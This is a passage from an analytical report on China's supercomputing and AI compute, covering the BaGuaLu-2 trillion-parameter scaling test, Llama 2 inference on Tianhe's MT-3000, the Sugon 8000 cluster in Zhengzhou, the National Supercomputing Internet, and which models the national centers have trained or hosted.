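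The study's claim to have cut training "from weeks to hours" is an estimate for the two larger models, because neither finished training. The estimate also depends on the amount of data per step, for which the study gives conflicting figures. If 1,000 steps cover 30 million arrangements, as stated in one place, CNIS could process the whole dataset once in about 12 hours. With batches of 4,000, one pass would take nearly four days, and training may need several passes.

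The FP32 comparison also overstates how well LineShine would compare on language models. A CNIS card is seven times as fast in FP16 as in FP32, while an LX2 is only twice as fast. The full CNIS machine has an FP16 peak of 21 EFLOP/s, almost double LineShine's 11. CNIS would probably be much faster for training in 16-bit formats.

CNIS's location is unknown. The study does not name a site or a card manufacturer, and neither does *TokaGLINT* (2026), a fusion simulation on "China's latest heterogeneous supercomputer". That machine matches CNIS in cards per node, FP64 speed and memory per card, so it is very likely the same system or a close relative. Both studies used software compatible with AMD's programming tools. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the cards were made by Hygon, whose CPUs descend from an AMD design.

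### Running Llama 2 on Tianhe's processor

In the best-documented language-model experiment on Tianhe hardware, Lu and colleagues built THInfer, a system for running Meta's Llama 2 models, which have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, on the MT-3000. The experiment involves inference, the running of a finished model. Inference uses the forward pass but has no backward pass, gradient exchange or optimizer, so good results are little evidence of how well the hardware would train models.

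A language model produces text in two stages. During prefill, the processor works through the whole prompt at once using large matrix multiplications. During decode, it generates one token at a time and has to read the model's parameters from memory for each one. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB in FP16, and an MT-3000 has 120 GB/s of bandwidth, so a single user would get fewer than nine tokens per second from one chip. Serving many prompts together solves much of this problem, because each reading of the parameters produces a token for every prompt.

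THInfer runs prefill and decode on separate groups of processor clusters, with a buffer between them. The prefill clusters save intermediate results for each prompt, and the decode clusters fetch them from the buffer when they are ready. If the buffer fills up, prefill stops taking new prompts, which prevents the decode clusters from running out of memory.

Lu and colleagues measured each technique's contribution on 12 clusters, equivalent to three chips. After they tuned the individual operations, a 30-billion-parameter model produced 3 tokens per second. Processing prompts together and dividing the model among clusters raised this to 27, and the buffered pipeline raised it to 34.

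The table compares groups of MT-3000s with two Nvidia GPUs, in tokens per second, for prompts of 512 tokens and replies of 128. The GPUs ran DeepSpeed, a program from Microsoft.

| Parameters | 8 MT-3000s | 2 V100S GPUs | 10 MT-3000s | 1 A800 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 781 | 481 | 975 | 584 |
| 13 billion | 241 | 273 | 301 | 345 |
| 30 billion | 81 | 7.7 | 105 | 116 |
| 70 billion | 64 | Out of memory | 64 | Out of memory |

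The MT-3000s are clearly faster on the smallest model. On the 13-billion-parameter model, they are slower with these prompts but 15 to 17% faster with prompts twice as long. The GPUs failed on the largest model because its parameters take up 140 GB, while two V100S cards have 64 GB between them and the A800 has 80 GB. The V100S cards were probably so slow on the 30-billion-parameter model because it nearly fills their memory.

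Lu and colleagues compared eight MT-3000 chips with two GPUs so that both sets would have the same peak FP16 speed. But their peak figure for the MT-3000 is probably half the true one, in which case the eight chips had twice the peak speed of the two GPUs. Throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of chips, so four MT-3000s, which would match the GPUs' peak speed, would produce about 390 tokens per second with the smallest model, compared with 481 on the GPUs.

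The GPU software was also a fairly weak baseline. Lu and colleagues say that a newer program, vLLM, raises speeds by a factor of two to four, but they did not test it. Their results show that the MT-3000 can run language models at a usable speed, but not that it does this better than a GPU.

The experiment was also small: its largest group had 18 chips, while Tianhe-3 has more than 110,000. Researchers are also working on training language models on the MT-3000, using the RATrain system mentioned earlier. But nobody appears to have published a language-model training run that used most of Tianhe-3, or released a finished model from one.

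### BaGuaLu-2 and a trillion-parameter model

In October 2026, a team led by Tsinghua University published a successor to BaGuaLu for GPUs. Jidong Zhai, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, worked on both systems. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports training a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters on 12,288 cards. The system sustained 2.012 EFLOP/s, with a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 35%. It was about twice as fast as the original BaGuaLu and used about an eighth as many processors.

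The cluster has 1,536 nodes with eight cards each. Each card has 64 GB of fast memory and a peak of 480 TFLOP/s in BF16. The model has 32 layers with 256 experts per layer and sends each token to six of them, so about 35 billion parameters are active for each token. BaGuaLu-2 divides the layers into eight stages on different cards and spreads the experts of each layer over 128 cards, two per card. At the reported speed, the cluster could process 15 trillion tokens in about 18 days.

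The paper is mainly about a memory problem. The memory each card needs for intermediate results depends on how many tokens its experts receive, which changes with every batch. In about 97% of training steps, the busiest card gets less than 1.2 times the average load. In the remaining 2.9%, the load can rise to 2.6 times the average, and a card that runs out of memory stops the entire run.

Older systems choose a fixed memory plan before training starts, which can lead to either crashes or slow training. In a test on 512 cards, a plan with little spare memory reached an MFU of 30.0% but crashed in about 2.9% of steps. Each restart took 284 seconds, as long as 16 normal steps, so restarts at that rate would add about 46% to the running time. A safer plan, which recomputes all the intermediate results of each layer, reached an MFU of only 24.6% but was still faster overall because it avoided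 the crashes.

BaGuaLu-2 adjusts its memory plan during training. It divides each batch into smaller pieces called micro-batches and gives each one a memory budget. Suppose a card has 40 GB free for the intermediate results of eight micro-batches, so each gets 5 GB at first. If a spike pushes the first to 12 GB, the system divides the remaining 28 GB among the other seven, which leaves 4 GB each. When a backward pass later frees memory, the next micro-batch can use it.

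To keep a micro-batch within its budget, the system can do any of the following for each operation:

- It can discard the intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass.
- It can move them to the CPU's memory and bring them back later.
- It can store them in a shorter number format, such as 8 bits instead of 16.

BaGuaLu-2 can still respond to a spike that appears late. The routing network assigns tokens to experts before the experts start work, so the system can detect an overload in advance and switch to recomputing all of the experts' results. All of these measures take extra time, but the system hides much of it by interleaving work from neighboring micro-batches, for example by moving one micro-batch's data while the card processes another.

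BaGuaLu-2 was on average 13 to 14% faster than two earlier systems across a range of cluster sizes. Adapting to spikes accounts for only a small part of this gain. When Zhai and colleagues added their improvements one at a time, finer control of memory made training 16% faster, interleaving added another 13%, and adapting to spikes added 5%. Avoiding crashes may matter more in practice than the comparison suggests, because they did not count the time a person takes to notice a crash and restart the run.

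The 35% MFU is a good result for such a large cluster, but a real training run might not match it. The 512-card test implies a batch of about 7 million tokens. If the 12,288-card run used the same amount of text per card, its batch would have been around 170 million tokens, more than 40 times the batch in the earlier example. A batch that large may be well past the point where extra tokens help, and a smaller one would probably lower the MFU.

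Zhai and colleagues report neither a finished trillion-parameter model nor test scores, so their experiment was also a scaling test. They took the general design from GLM, a Chinese family of language models, and changed its dimensions to suit the hardware.

The paper doesn't name the card's manufacturer or the cluster's location, and refers only to "our vendor's GPU". The cards have the same amount of memory as those in CNIS and nearly the same 16-bit speed, and each node has the same number of network links. The team may have used part of CNIS or another cluster with similar cards. The results are good evidence of what this kind of hardware can do, but they don't prove that any national supercomputing center has trained a large language model.

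### Comparing the experiments

| Experiment | Hardware | Model size | Speed | Share of peak | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaGuaLu | 96,000 New Sunway nodes | 14.5 trillion parameters | Over 1 EFLOP/s, mixed precision | About 19% | Scaling test |
| Flame simulation | 98,304 New Sunway nodes | Several small networks | 1.18 EFLOP/s, mixed precision | 22% | Use of finished networks |
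| Atomic forces, largest model | 20,480 LineShine nodes | 11.5 billion parameters | 1.20 EFLOP/s, FP32 | 24% | Scaling test |
| Atomic forces, largest model | 45,056 CNIS cards | 11.5 billion parameters | 1.05 EFLOP/s, FP32 | 36% | Scaling test |
| Atomic forces, smallest model | LineShine or CNIS | 1.09 billion parameters | Not given | Not given | Completed training run |
| THInfer | 8 MT-3000 chips | 7 to 70 billion parameters | 64 to 781 tokens per second | Not given | Use of finished models |
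| BaGuaLu-2 | 12,288 cards at an unnamed site | 1.04 trillion parameters | 2.01 EFLOP/s, BF16 | 35% | Scaling test |

None of these experiments appears to have produced a model with many outside users. The only completed training run produced a scientific model with about a billion parameters.

The shares of peak are not fully comparable. The atomic-force study measures FP32 work against the FP32 peak. On CNIS, 1.05 EFLOP/s is 36% of that peak but only 5% of the same cards' theoretical FP16 peak. The counting methods also differ, because MFU includes only the arithmetic that a model requires, while the atomic-force study used a profiler, which counts the operations a program actually performs. If a program repeats calculations to save memory, a profiler counts them again and gives a higher share of peak than MFU would.

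## The Zhengzhou accelerator cluster and the National Supercomputing Internet

The atomic-force study did not say where CNIS is located, but at least part of the system is probably in Zhengzhou. Henan Daily's *算力，凭什么“选中”郑州？* (2026) reported that the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology had used 45,000 cards of a new cluster there for an atomic-scale simulation, with better accuracy than comparable foreign models. The atomic-force study used 45,056 cards on CNIS and also compared its accuracy with that of leading models, so the article and the study most likely describe the same work.

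Sugon built the new cluster, called Sugon 8000 or Dengfeng, at the core node of the National Supercomputing Internet. In July 2026 the company announced that the cluster was complete, with 100,000 Chinese-made accelerator cards, about eight times as many as BaGuaLu-2 used. How much the cluster adds to state-run AI capacity depends on who controls it and on whether one training job can use all the cards together.

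### Cards, network and cooling

Sugon assembled the cluster from smaller systems called scaleX. The first one has 16 cabinets of 640 cards each, or 10,240 cards, and a total speed of over 5 EFLOP/s (Li Wenyao, 2025, *国产万卡超集群真机亮相 中科曙光发布scaleX系统*). Li's launch report doesn't specify the number format, but the figure is almost certainly 16-bit, because it comes to about 490 TFLOP/s per card, close to the 480 TFLOP/s in BF16 of BaGuaLu-2's cards. At that speed, 100,000 cards would have a 16-bit peak of about 49 EFLOP/s, more than four times LineShine's.

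The cards probably come from Hygon, which is on the US Entity List along with Sugon. *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* (Chen Xi, 2026) names Hygon as a supplier of the cluster's chips. Sugon owns a 7 billion yuan stake in Hygon and buys CPUs and accelerators from it, according to a bond prospectus summary in China Securities Journal (2026).

The cluster supports number formats from FP64 down to INT8, so like LineShine, it can run simulations and AI on the same hardware. Supporting this range probably reduces its 16-bit speed somewhat.

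Sugon also designed the network, scaleFabric, whose links carry 400 gigabits per second. It lets one node read another's memory directly, without interrupting the other node's processor. *探访国家超算互联网核心节点* (Yang Jie, 2026), a report from a visit to the site, gave the delay between nodes as 0.9 microseconds and the maximum size of a single network as more than 110,000 cards.

Sugon cools the computing equipment by submerging it in a fluorinated liquid that boils at about 50°C. The equipment runs at 80 to 90°C, so the liquid boils and carries the heat away as vapor. People's Daily's *首个全国产10万卡人工智能超集群正式投用 “超级大脑”运转起来* (2026) explains that a condenser then turns the vapor back into liquid, and water from a nearby lake absorbs the heat. Yang Jie reported that cooling and other overheads add only 4% to the power the computers use.

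A cabinet can draw up to 750 kilowatts, according to Sugon's reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). About 156 full cabinets would hold 100,000 cards and draw up to 117 megawatts, nearly three times as much as LineShine draws.

### Who owns and runs the cluster

Sugon built the cluster but probably doesn't own it. In its stock exchange filing, Sugon described its role as 承建, which normally means building something under contract. Its accounts support this. According to the bond prospectus, the whole company spent 917 million yuan on buildings, equipment and other long-term assets in 2025. If all of that had gone into the first 30,000 cards, which began trial operation in February 2026, Sugon would have spent about 31,000 yuan per card, including servers, network and cooling. That looks too low for modern accelerators, though Sugon may record some of the cost in 2026.

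The client's identity does not appear to be public. Sugon has a stake worth only 5.3 million yuan in a cloud company in Zhengzhou. Henan Daily interviewed an expert from the core node's "engineering center", which probably runs the site day to day, but the newspaper did not say who owns the center.

The state's role in the platform is clearer. The Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guided the creation of the consortium behind it, according to the consortium's *超算互联网白皮书* (2024). Public research programs also supported Sugon's development. The exchange filing lists a national project from 2021 to develop a "Sugon 8000" high-performance computer, although the design probably changed a lot over the next five years.

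The core node is separate from the city's older, university-run National Supercomputing Center, whose main machine is Songshan. Zhengzhou University also pays for services at that center, and in December 2021 it signed a 1.465 million yuan contract for the center's network security. The two sites are easy to confuse because Songshan is a mountain near Zhengzhou and Dengfeng, which also means "reaching the summit", is the city at its foot.

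Sugon 8000 is therefore state-backed but not part of a national supercomputing center. Estimates of AI capacity should list it separately, because its 16-bit peak is about twice that of New Sunway, Tianhe-3 and LineShine combined.

### What Sugon installed, opened and tested

The cluster grew in stages over about seven months.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| December 18, 2025 | Sugon shows the first 10,240-card system at a conference in Kunshan |
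| February 2026 | Three such systems, with over 30,000 cards, begin trial operation at the core node |
| April 2026 | Sugon expands the cluster to 60,000 cards |
| July 8, 2026 | The core node officially opens and offers more than 100,000 cards to outside users |
| July 10, 2026 | Sugon announces that the 100,000-card cluster is complete |
| September 18, 2026 | Sugon and a government weather center announce a global forecast test |
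| October 18, 2026 | Press reports say that more than 20 applications have run on the full system |

The stages up to April are the best documented, because Sugon reported the February and April installations to the stock exchange, where a false statement could bring penalties. The evidence for the last 40,000 cards is weaker. Global Times' *China's national supercomputing internet 'core node' goes online* (2026) took the figure of more than 100,000 from another newspaper's coverage of a conference in Zhengzhou. Chen's report on the completion matches *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* (2026) almost word for word. That text had appeared online the same morning under the label "commercial news", so Chen's report is best read as a company announcement.

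Reporters have seen rows of working cabinets at the site, but no one can confirm the number of cards from a visit. The cluster has no TOP500 result either. Henan Daily wrongly calls Sugon 8000 the world's only single cluster of 100,000 cards, when xAI's Colossus 2 has more than five times as many.

### Ten thousand cards at a time

In its July announcement, Sugon said that more than 70 applications had each scaled to 10,000 cards, about a tenth of the cluster. These card counts can't be added together, and they aren't evidence that a single training job used all 100,000 cards.

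Sugon itself doesn't claim that. Li Bin, a senior vice president, told Yang Jie that no large model could yet run on 100,000 cards. Li said that even a developer with that many cards would struggle to improve a model's performance without more joint work on the algorithms. According to Li, leading Chinese AI companies have completed full pretraining runs at the 10,000-card scale, including runs for a large language model and a world model (which predicts how its surroundings will change). Li did not name the companies or the models. At this scale, the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take about six weeks to train at an MFU of 35%.

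Simulations have used more of the cluster. *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026) reports that over 20 applications have run on the full system. This is plausible because simulations usually depend less than training on communication across the whole machine.

The weather test has the best outside support because a center under the China Meteorological Administration announced it jointly with Sugon. Xinhua's *China's AI supercluster completes 10-day global forecast in under an hour* (2026) reports that the model produced a ten-day global forecast at 5-kilometer resolution in less than an hour. The article doesn't give the number of cards, so the result shows that the cluster is useful for forecasting but not how well it scales.

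If CNIS is part of Sugon 8000, the atomic-force study is much better evidence than the announcements because, unlike them, it measured how training speed changed as the number of cards grew. The 54% efficiency it found with a fixed batch would probably be lower on 100,000 cards, which fits what Li said about large models.

Counts of supported applications are less informative because the sources are probably counting different things. Sugon reported over 300 in July, and ten days later Henan Daily reported nearly 1,000. Xinhua reported nearly 200 industry applications and more than 500 large models in September.

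People's Daily reported that the cluster ran at full load in its first week and processed over 150,000 jobs a day. At full load, 100,000 cards provide 2.4 million card-hours a day, so the average job used at most 16 card-hours, equivalent to running two eight-card nodes for an hour. A few large training runs could still have used much of the computing time, but most jobs must have been small.

### How the platform handles a job

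The National Supercomputing Internet opened in April 2024. Cao Zhennan, deputy director of a national research center for high-performance computing, compared it to the shopping sites JD and Taobao (quoted in Yang Xue, 2026, *国产算力,撑起AI产业脊梁*).

A job goes through these steps:

1. **Listing.** Computing sites and software developers offer their products in the store. The platform's website lists AI computing, high-performance computing, storage, cloud servers, whole physical servers and software. By the end of 2025 it had more than 7,200 application products.
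2. **Registration.** A user opens an account. Since the core node opened, new users have received 200 free card-hours, 10 million tokens of use on hosted models and 500 GB of storage.
3. **Submission.** The user submits a job online and doesn't need to know where the hardware is.
4. **Matching.** The platform looks for a site with suitable free capacity and sends the job there.
5. **Local scheduling.** The site's own software assigns the job to particular nodes, or makes it wait until enough are free. Sugon's scheduler, Gridview, can manage 100,000 cards and handle more than 10,000 tasks per second, according to the exchange filing.
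6. **Charging.** The free package suggests that the platform charges for accelerators by the card-hour, for hosted models by the token and for storage by volume. Henan province also gives out vouchers worth up to 50 million yuan a year to help smaller companies pay for computing.

The free 200 card-hours would run eight cards for 25 hours, enough to test a program or adapt a small model. Training the 70-billion-parameter example would take about 10 million card-hours at an MFU of 35%, or 10,000 cards for six weeks. A developer who wants that much computing time almost certainly has to negotiate a separate agreement, because an ordinary queue can't keep that many cards available for so long.

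The platform is also supposed to pay for itself. The consortium's white paper describes a business model in which computing site owners, companies that run applications, and application developers all contribute and share the income. Site owners therefore have a reason to list spare capacity, but they also have a reason to keep their best hardware for customers outside the platform who pay more.

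### What the platform's totals include

In July 2026 the platform reported over 3.5 million CPU cores, 250,000 GPU cards and 1.4 million users. "GPU" here covers accelerator cards in general. The total probably includes Sugon 8000, in which case one site provides about two-fifths of the cards.

The platform's CPU total can't include everything at the national supercomputing centers. LineShine alone has 13.8 million cores, almost four times the platform's total. Either the total leaves out the largest machines, or it counts only the part of each machine that its owner offers for rent.

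The number of users probably refers to registered accounts, so the number of jobs is better evidence of real use. The platform had run 196 million jobs by the end of 2025, with a peak of 1.03 million in one day. But most of these jobs must have been small, so the total is weak evidence of large-scale training.

The other 150,000 or so cards are at sites with many different owners. In October 2024, for example, the platform connected to a city computing network that links Zhengzhou with Qingyang and Hami, two cities far to the west, according to Zhengzhou Evening News (2024). The aim was to share capacity between regions. The connection gave users access to more machines without combining them into a single computer.

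### Why pooled cards are not one training cluster

The difference between pooled and connected cards matters when they exchange gradients. If a developer trains the 70-billion-parameter model on one scaleX system of 10,240 cards, with 4 million tokens per batch and an MFU of 35%, each step takes about one second. The copies of the model exchange their gradients over thousands of fast links, and most of this can happen while the cards are still calculating.

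The developer then adds an identical system in another city and gives each site half of the batch. The arithmetic now takes only half a second. But before either site can update its parameters, it needs the other site's gradients:

1. Each site averages the gradients from its own copies of the model, which leaves it with 140 GB of data.
2. The sites send each other data and combine their averages. Each has to send and receive about 140 GB in total.
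3. Both sites update their parameters and start the next step.

The second stage takes about 11 seconds over a dedicated 100-gigabit-per-second line. A step that took one second at a single site therefore takes nearly 12, so doubling the number of cards makes training almost 12 times slower. To complete the exchange within half a second, the sites would need a line of more than 2 terabits per second in each direction.

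Distance also adds delay. Data from Zhengzhou can reach most major Chinese cities within 5 milliseconds, according to Henan Daily, but that is about 5,500 times the 0.9-microsecond delay between nodes in the cluster. The delay hardly matters for one large transfer of gradients, but it matters a lot if a developer splits individual layers between sites, because the cards then have to exchange partial results several times per layer. With 80 layers and four exchanges in each, a 5-millisecond delay alone would add 1.6 seconds to every training step.

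The core node's expert told Henan Daily that Zhengzhou's central location suits the cluster because training is very sensitive to network delay. Training is indeed sensitive to delay, but the delay that matters is inside the building. A central location mainly helps people who send data to the cluster or use a finished model running on it.

Developers can reduce the problem by letting each site train separately for several hundred steps and then averaging the parameters. Exchanging parameters every 500 steps adds only about 5% to the training time, but the two copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can reduce the benefit of the extra hardware. Sites with different chips also need different software, and the faster site has to wait for the slower one or do more of the work.

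The pool is much better suited to work that doesn't need constant communication. A thousand users can each adapt a small model at a different site, and a company can run copies of a finished model in several cities. But the largest training job the platform can run efficiently depends on the size of its largest connected cluster, not on its total of 250,000 cards.

### The second 100,000-card system

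On the day it announced the completion of Sugon 8000, Sugon also agreed with the AI for Science Institute in Beijing to develop a second system of the same size. The new system will also use Chinese cards and combine simulation with AI. Sugon's announcement gave no location, completion date or source of funding. Xinhua's September report and Wang and Ma's October report on the first cluster don't mention the second.

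Estimates of current capacity should therefore leave it out. It could still arrive quickly, since Sugon went from showing a 10,240-card system to announcing a 100,000-card cluster in less than seven months. The timing will probably depend more on funding and chip supply than on the design. Even then, a second cluster would let more people train models at the 10,000-card scale, but it wouldn't make much larger training runs possible unless Sugon and AI developers solve the problems that Li described.

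## What users have trained and run at the centers

Most jobs on the National Supercomputing Internet are small, as is most of the known AI work at the national centers. Several centers have announced models by name, but in most cases they have either built on someone else's model or just run it for local users. The only language model that a center probably trained from scratch comes from Tianjin.

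### Named models by center

The table covers six cities. "From scratch" means that the developers started with random parameters, and "adapted" that they trained a finished model further.

| City | Model | Developer | Parameters | Purpose | Hardware | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin | Tianhe Tianyuan | The center | Unknown | General Chinese language model | Chinese machines, models unknown | Probably from scratch |
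| Tianjin (probable) | Llama 2 | Meta; Lu and colleagues ported it | 7 to 70 billion | Text generation | MT-3000 | Run only |
| Zhengzhou | Kunshu | The center and the Henan Academy of Geology | Unknown | Geology | Songshan (probable) | Adapted |
| Zhengzhou | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | Teaching and research | Unknown | Run only |
| Zhengzhou | Air-quality agent | The center and a provincial monitoring agency | Unknown | Pollution and wind forecasts | Chinese accelerator cards | In use; training unknown |
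| Shenzhen | Atomic-force model | A team including the center's director | 1.09 billion | Chemistry and materials | LineShine or CNIS | From scratch |
| Wuxi (site uncertain) | BaGuaLu test models | A team led by Tsinghua University | 14.5 trillion in the main speed test | Scaling test | New Sunway | Partly trained |
| Guangzhou | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jinan | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

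Users may be training models at Guangzhou and Jinan even though the entries for those centers are unknown. A university group that trains a small model for its own research has little reason to announce where it did so. The Guangzhou center expected Tianhe Xingyi to meet demand for large-model training, according to China Daily's *New-generation supercomputer unveiled* (2023), but an expectation stated at a launch event is weak evidence of later use.

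Descriptions of LineShine emphasize running large models more than training them. Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) lists scientific AI and large-model inference among the machine's uses, but not large-model training. The Guangdong High-Performance Computing Society's *重磅登顶全球 TOP500！* (2026), an account of the chief designer's speech at the TOP500 ceremony, also lists AI inference, alongside scientific computing and simulation.

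Some models that could be mistaken for the centers' work have no known connection to them. In June 2026, a Shenzhen team from a local college, two research institutions and Huawei further trained all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a model FLOPs utilization above 30%, according to IT Home's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026). The team used a cluster of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators and worked with Shenzhicheng AI, a local computing platform separate from the national center.

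The National Supercomputing Internet's model catalog can also cause confusion about where models were trained. Zhao (2026) reported in *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区* that six large models had joined the catalog within a month. Developers can download the models' parameters from the platform, but the models could have been trained anywhere. The largest version of Nex-N2.5, one of the six, builds on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

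### Tianjin's language model

The Tianjin center launched the language model Tianhe Tianyuan in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. It trained the model on about 350 billion tokens of Chinese text, as Ma, Liu and Yang (2023) reported in *China unveils supercomputer-powered rival to ChatGPT*. The text included novels, ancient literature, encyclopedias, news, and specialist material on law, healthcare and traditional Chinese medicine.

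The token count suggests that the center trained the model from scratch. It is slightly higher than GPT-3's 300 billion, and adapting a finished model to Chinese usually takes far fewer tokens. But the center could have started from an existing model and trained it for a long time.

Without a parameter count, it's impossible to calculate how much computing the model took, but the 6ND formula gives a range. With 10 billion parameters, training would require

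6 × 10^10 × (3.5 × 10^11) = 2.1 × 10^22 FLOPs

At an MFU of 10%, the whole of Tianhe-3 could do this in about 11 hours, and a tenth of the machine could do it in less than five days. A model with 100 billion parameters would take ten times as long, but it would still need only a thirtieth of the arithmetic for the earlier 70-billion-parameter example. The project was therefore well within the center's capacity.

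It is less certain that the training ran on Tianhe-3. The center credited "domestic supercomputing and intelligent computing platforms", which probably means that it used at least some separate AI hardware. The timing of software development also suggests this. In November 2023, half a year after the launch, researchers at Nankai University and NUDT submitted a paper on a library for training language models on Tianhe's MT-3000 processor. *MTTorch* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes fast versions of the main operations for the chip, packaged so that different versions of PyTorch could load them without changes to PyTorch itself.

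MTTorch made some core operations up to eight times faster on one of the chip's four clusters, and training speed rose almost in proportion to the number of nodes. These ratios don't show what share of the chip's peak speed the library reached. If the Tianjin center did train Tianyuan on MT-3000s, its staff probably had to write much of this software themselves first.

The headline compares Tianyuan with ChatGPT, but Ma and colleagues give no test results and name no outside users. Tianyuan is good evidence that the center wanted to train language models and had enough hardware for a small or medium-sized one, but not that anyone outside the center preferred Tianyuan to the models commercial developers were releasing at the time.

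The center has since turned toward scientific models. In June 2026 it began building a training platform for "AI for science", according to Tianjin Radio's *天河“文曲星元”科学智能（AI4S）训练场启动建设* (2026). The platform already supported model training and use in disease targets, drug screening, new materials, climate prediction and nuclear fusion. These areas suit a supercomputer better than chatbots do, because simulations on the same machine can produce the training data.

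### Zhengzhou's geology model and air-quality agent

Kunshu, a language model for geologists, is a more typical project. A team led by the Zhengzhou center's director, Shang Jiandong, launched it with the Henan Academy of Geology in July 2025. Zhengzhou University's *ZZU unveils Kunshu geological language model* (2025) describes the model's design as a "task-driven grouped mixture of LoRA experts".

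LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to adapt a finished model. The developers freeze the original parameters and add a small correction to each large matrix:

W' = W + BA

W is the frozen matrix, and B and A are two narrow matrices that the developers train. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it contains 67 million parameters. With a width of 16, B and A together contain 262,144, or 0.4% as many. A mixture of LoRA experts has several such pairs and a router that chooses between them. In Kunshu, each group of experts probably handles one kind of task, such as answering questions or interpreting survey data.

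This saves memory because only the small matrices need gradients and optimizer data. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the requirement falls from 1.1 terabytes to about 145 gigabytes, plus intermediate results. It also saves about a third of the arithmetic per token, since the machine doesn't calculate gradients for the frozen parameters.

The larger reduction in compute comes from using less text. Adapting the 70-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens would take about 2.8 × 10^20 FLOPs, or roughly eight hours on 64 cards like those in BaGuaLu-2's cluster at an MFU of 30%. The compute used to train Kunshu is unknown because its size, base model and training data are not public, but its design doesn't require a large share of a supercomputer.

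The public can try Kunshu through the center. That is better evidence of use than a press release alone, but the university gives no user numbers or test scores. The most useful test would compare Kunshu with its base model on geological questions that were in neither model's training data, because without that comparison there's no way to tell how much the adaptation helped.

The air-quality agent has a clearer customer, Henan's environmental monitoring agency, which worked with the center to put it into routine operation. It forecasts wind and PM2.5 (fine-particle pollution) in real time and issues warnings automatically. Henan Daily reported that this was the first such deployment on Chinese DCUs, Hygon's name for its accelerator cards. This is the strongest case of outside use in Zhengzhou, because an agency that depends on a forecast every day has reason to notice when it fails. The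 agent's accuracy is still unknown, as is whether the center trained the underlying model or only adapted and installed it.

The center also runs inference on models that are already trained. In February 2025, the center and two university departments installed the full DeepSeek-R1 on the center's equipment for staff and students, according to Zhengzhou University's *ZZU Deploys Full-Powered DeepSeek to Drive Innovation in Teaching and Research* (2025). A video-analysis platform on Songshan can process around 10,000 camera feeds at once for city security, according to Henan Daily. The video platform may well use more computing time over a year than Kunshu's training did.

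### Which hardware runs the AI jobs

Zhengzhou runs at least some of its AI work on accelerator cards. It didn't have to buy a second machine to do so, because its Songshan system combines Hygon CPUs with Hygon accelerators, and AI jobs and simulations can use the same hardware. The university doesn't specify what equipment it uses for DeepSeek-R1. In an 8-bit format, the model takes up 671 gigabytes, which would fit on two nodes with eight 64-gigabyte cards each.

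The type and size of any separate AI hardware in Tianjin are unknown. Any cards added recently at the seven listed centers are probably Chinese because of the US listings.

Those cards are getting easier to use, at least for inference. In November 2026, Hygon announced that its DCUs could run a new China Telecom language model on the day of its release, according to Yicai's *海光DCU支持中国电信星辰新模型* (2026). Nobody has reported getting new models to run that quickly on Sunway or Tianhe processors. A center with both kinds of hardware would therefore have good reason to run language models on the cards and keep the older machine for simulation.

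### Clients, jobs and prices

Tianjin Radio reported in October 2026 that the Tianjin center handled more than 20,000 jobs a day for over 10,000 users across the country. The users are organizations and companies, 60% of them in Beijing, Tianjin or the surrounding province of Hebei, according to a second report from the station that day. Clients now approach the center for computing time, which its staff used to go out and offer.

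The first report doesn't separate AI from simulation in its count of 20,000 jobs, although its headline credits "Tianhe AI computing power". The AI share of the center's work is unknown. Even a count of AI jobs wouldn't show how much computing time AI used. For example, if 19,999 non-AI jobs each used one node for an hour on the same day that a single training run used 8,000 nodes all day, AI would account for 0.005% of the jobs but 91% of the computing time. If thousands of short jobs ran small trained models instead, AI could account for most of the jobs but little of the computing time.

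According to Tianjin Radio, the center's computing power has shortened drug development from ten years to one or two. That figure probably refers to the early research stage, when computers can speed up the search for promising molecules. Patients in clinical trials still have to take a drug for months or years before anybody knows whether it works.

Clients usually get time on a supercomputer through a queue. This works well for small jobs but wastes capacity on very large ones, because the scheduler has to keep free nodes idle until enough others finish their current jobs. If those jobs finish at an even rate over 24 hours, gathering 8,000 nodes leaves each one idle for 12 hours on average, or 96,000 node-hours in total. Short jobs can use some of this idle time. A center can also reserve nodes in advance, but then other clients have to wait.

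It is unclear how much the Tianjin and Wuxi centers charge clients per node-hour, and university partners may pay less than companies.

A new AI cluster in Shaoguan, in northern Guangdong, has over 10,000 Ascend cards and cost about 5.5 billion yuan, according to Southern Daily's *大湾区首个“国芯训国模”万卡智算集群韶关上线* (2026). If the owner spreads that cost over five years of continuous use, each card-hour costs about 13 yuan before electricity and staff. By this rough estimate, supplying a job of 400,000 card-hours would cost about 5 million yuan, a tenth of the most that Henan gives out in computing vouchers in a year. Subsidies on that scale can help many small companies test ideas but can't pay for many large training runs.

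### Where leading developers trained their models

The best evidence suggests that leading Chinese models were trained on company clusters and other AI clusters, not at the national centers. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a DeepSeek paper, describes the company's own cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs. It calls TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A unsuitable for training because they focus on FP64 and don't support FP16. That objection doesn't apply to New Sunway or Tianhe-3, which both have fast FP16 arithmetic.

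An and colleagues' other reasons for owning a cluster would apply to renting any machine. They estimated that renting from a cloud for about two years could cost as much as buying a cluster. Their servers reached 83% of the speed of Nvidia's standard design at 60% of the price. They also designed the network and scheduler together, which a customer in a public queue can't do. The cluster has two zones with few links between them, so the scheduler lets only one job at a time span both.

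| Developer | Model or use | Reported hardware |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Earlier training work | Own cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s |
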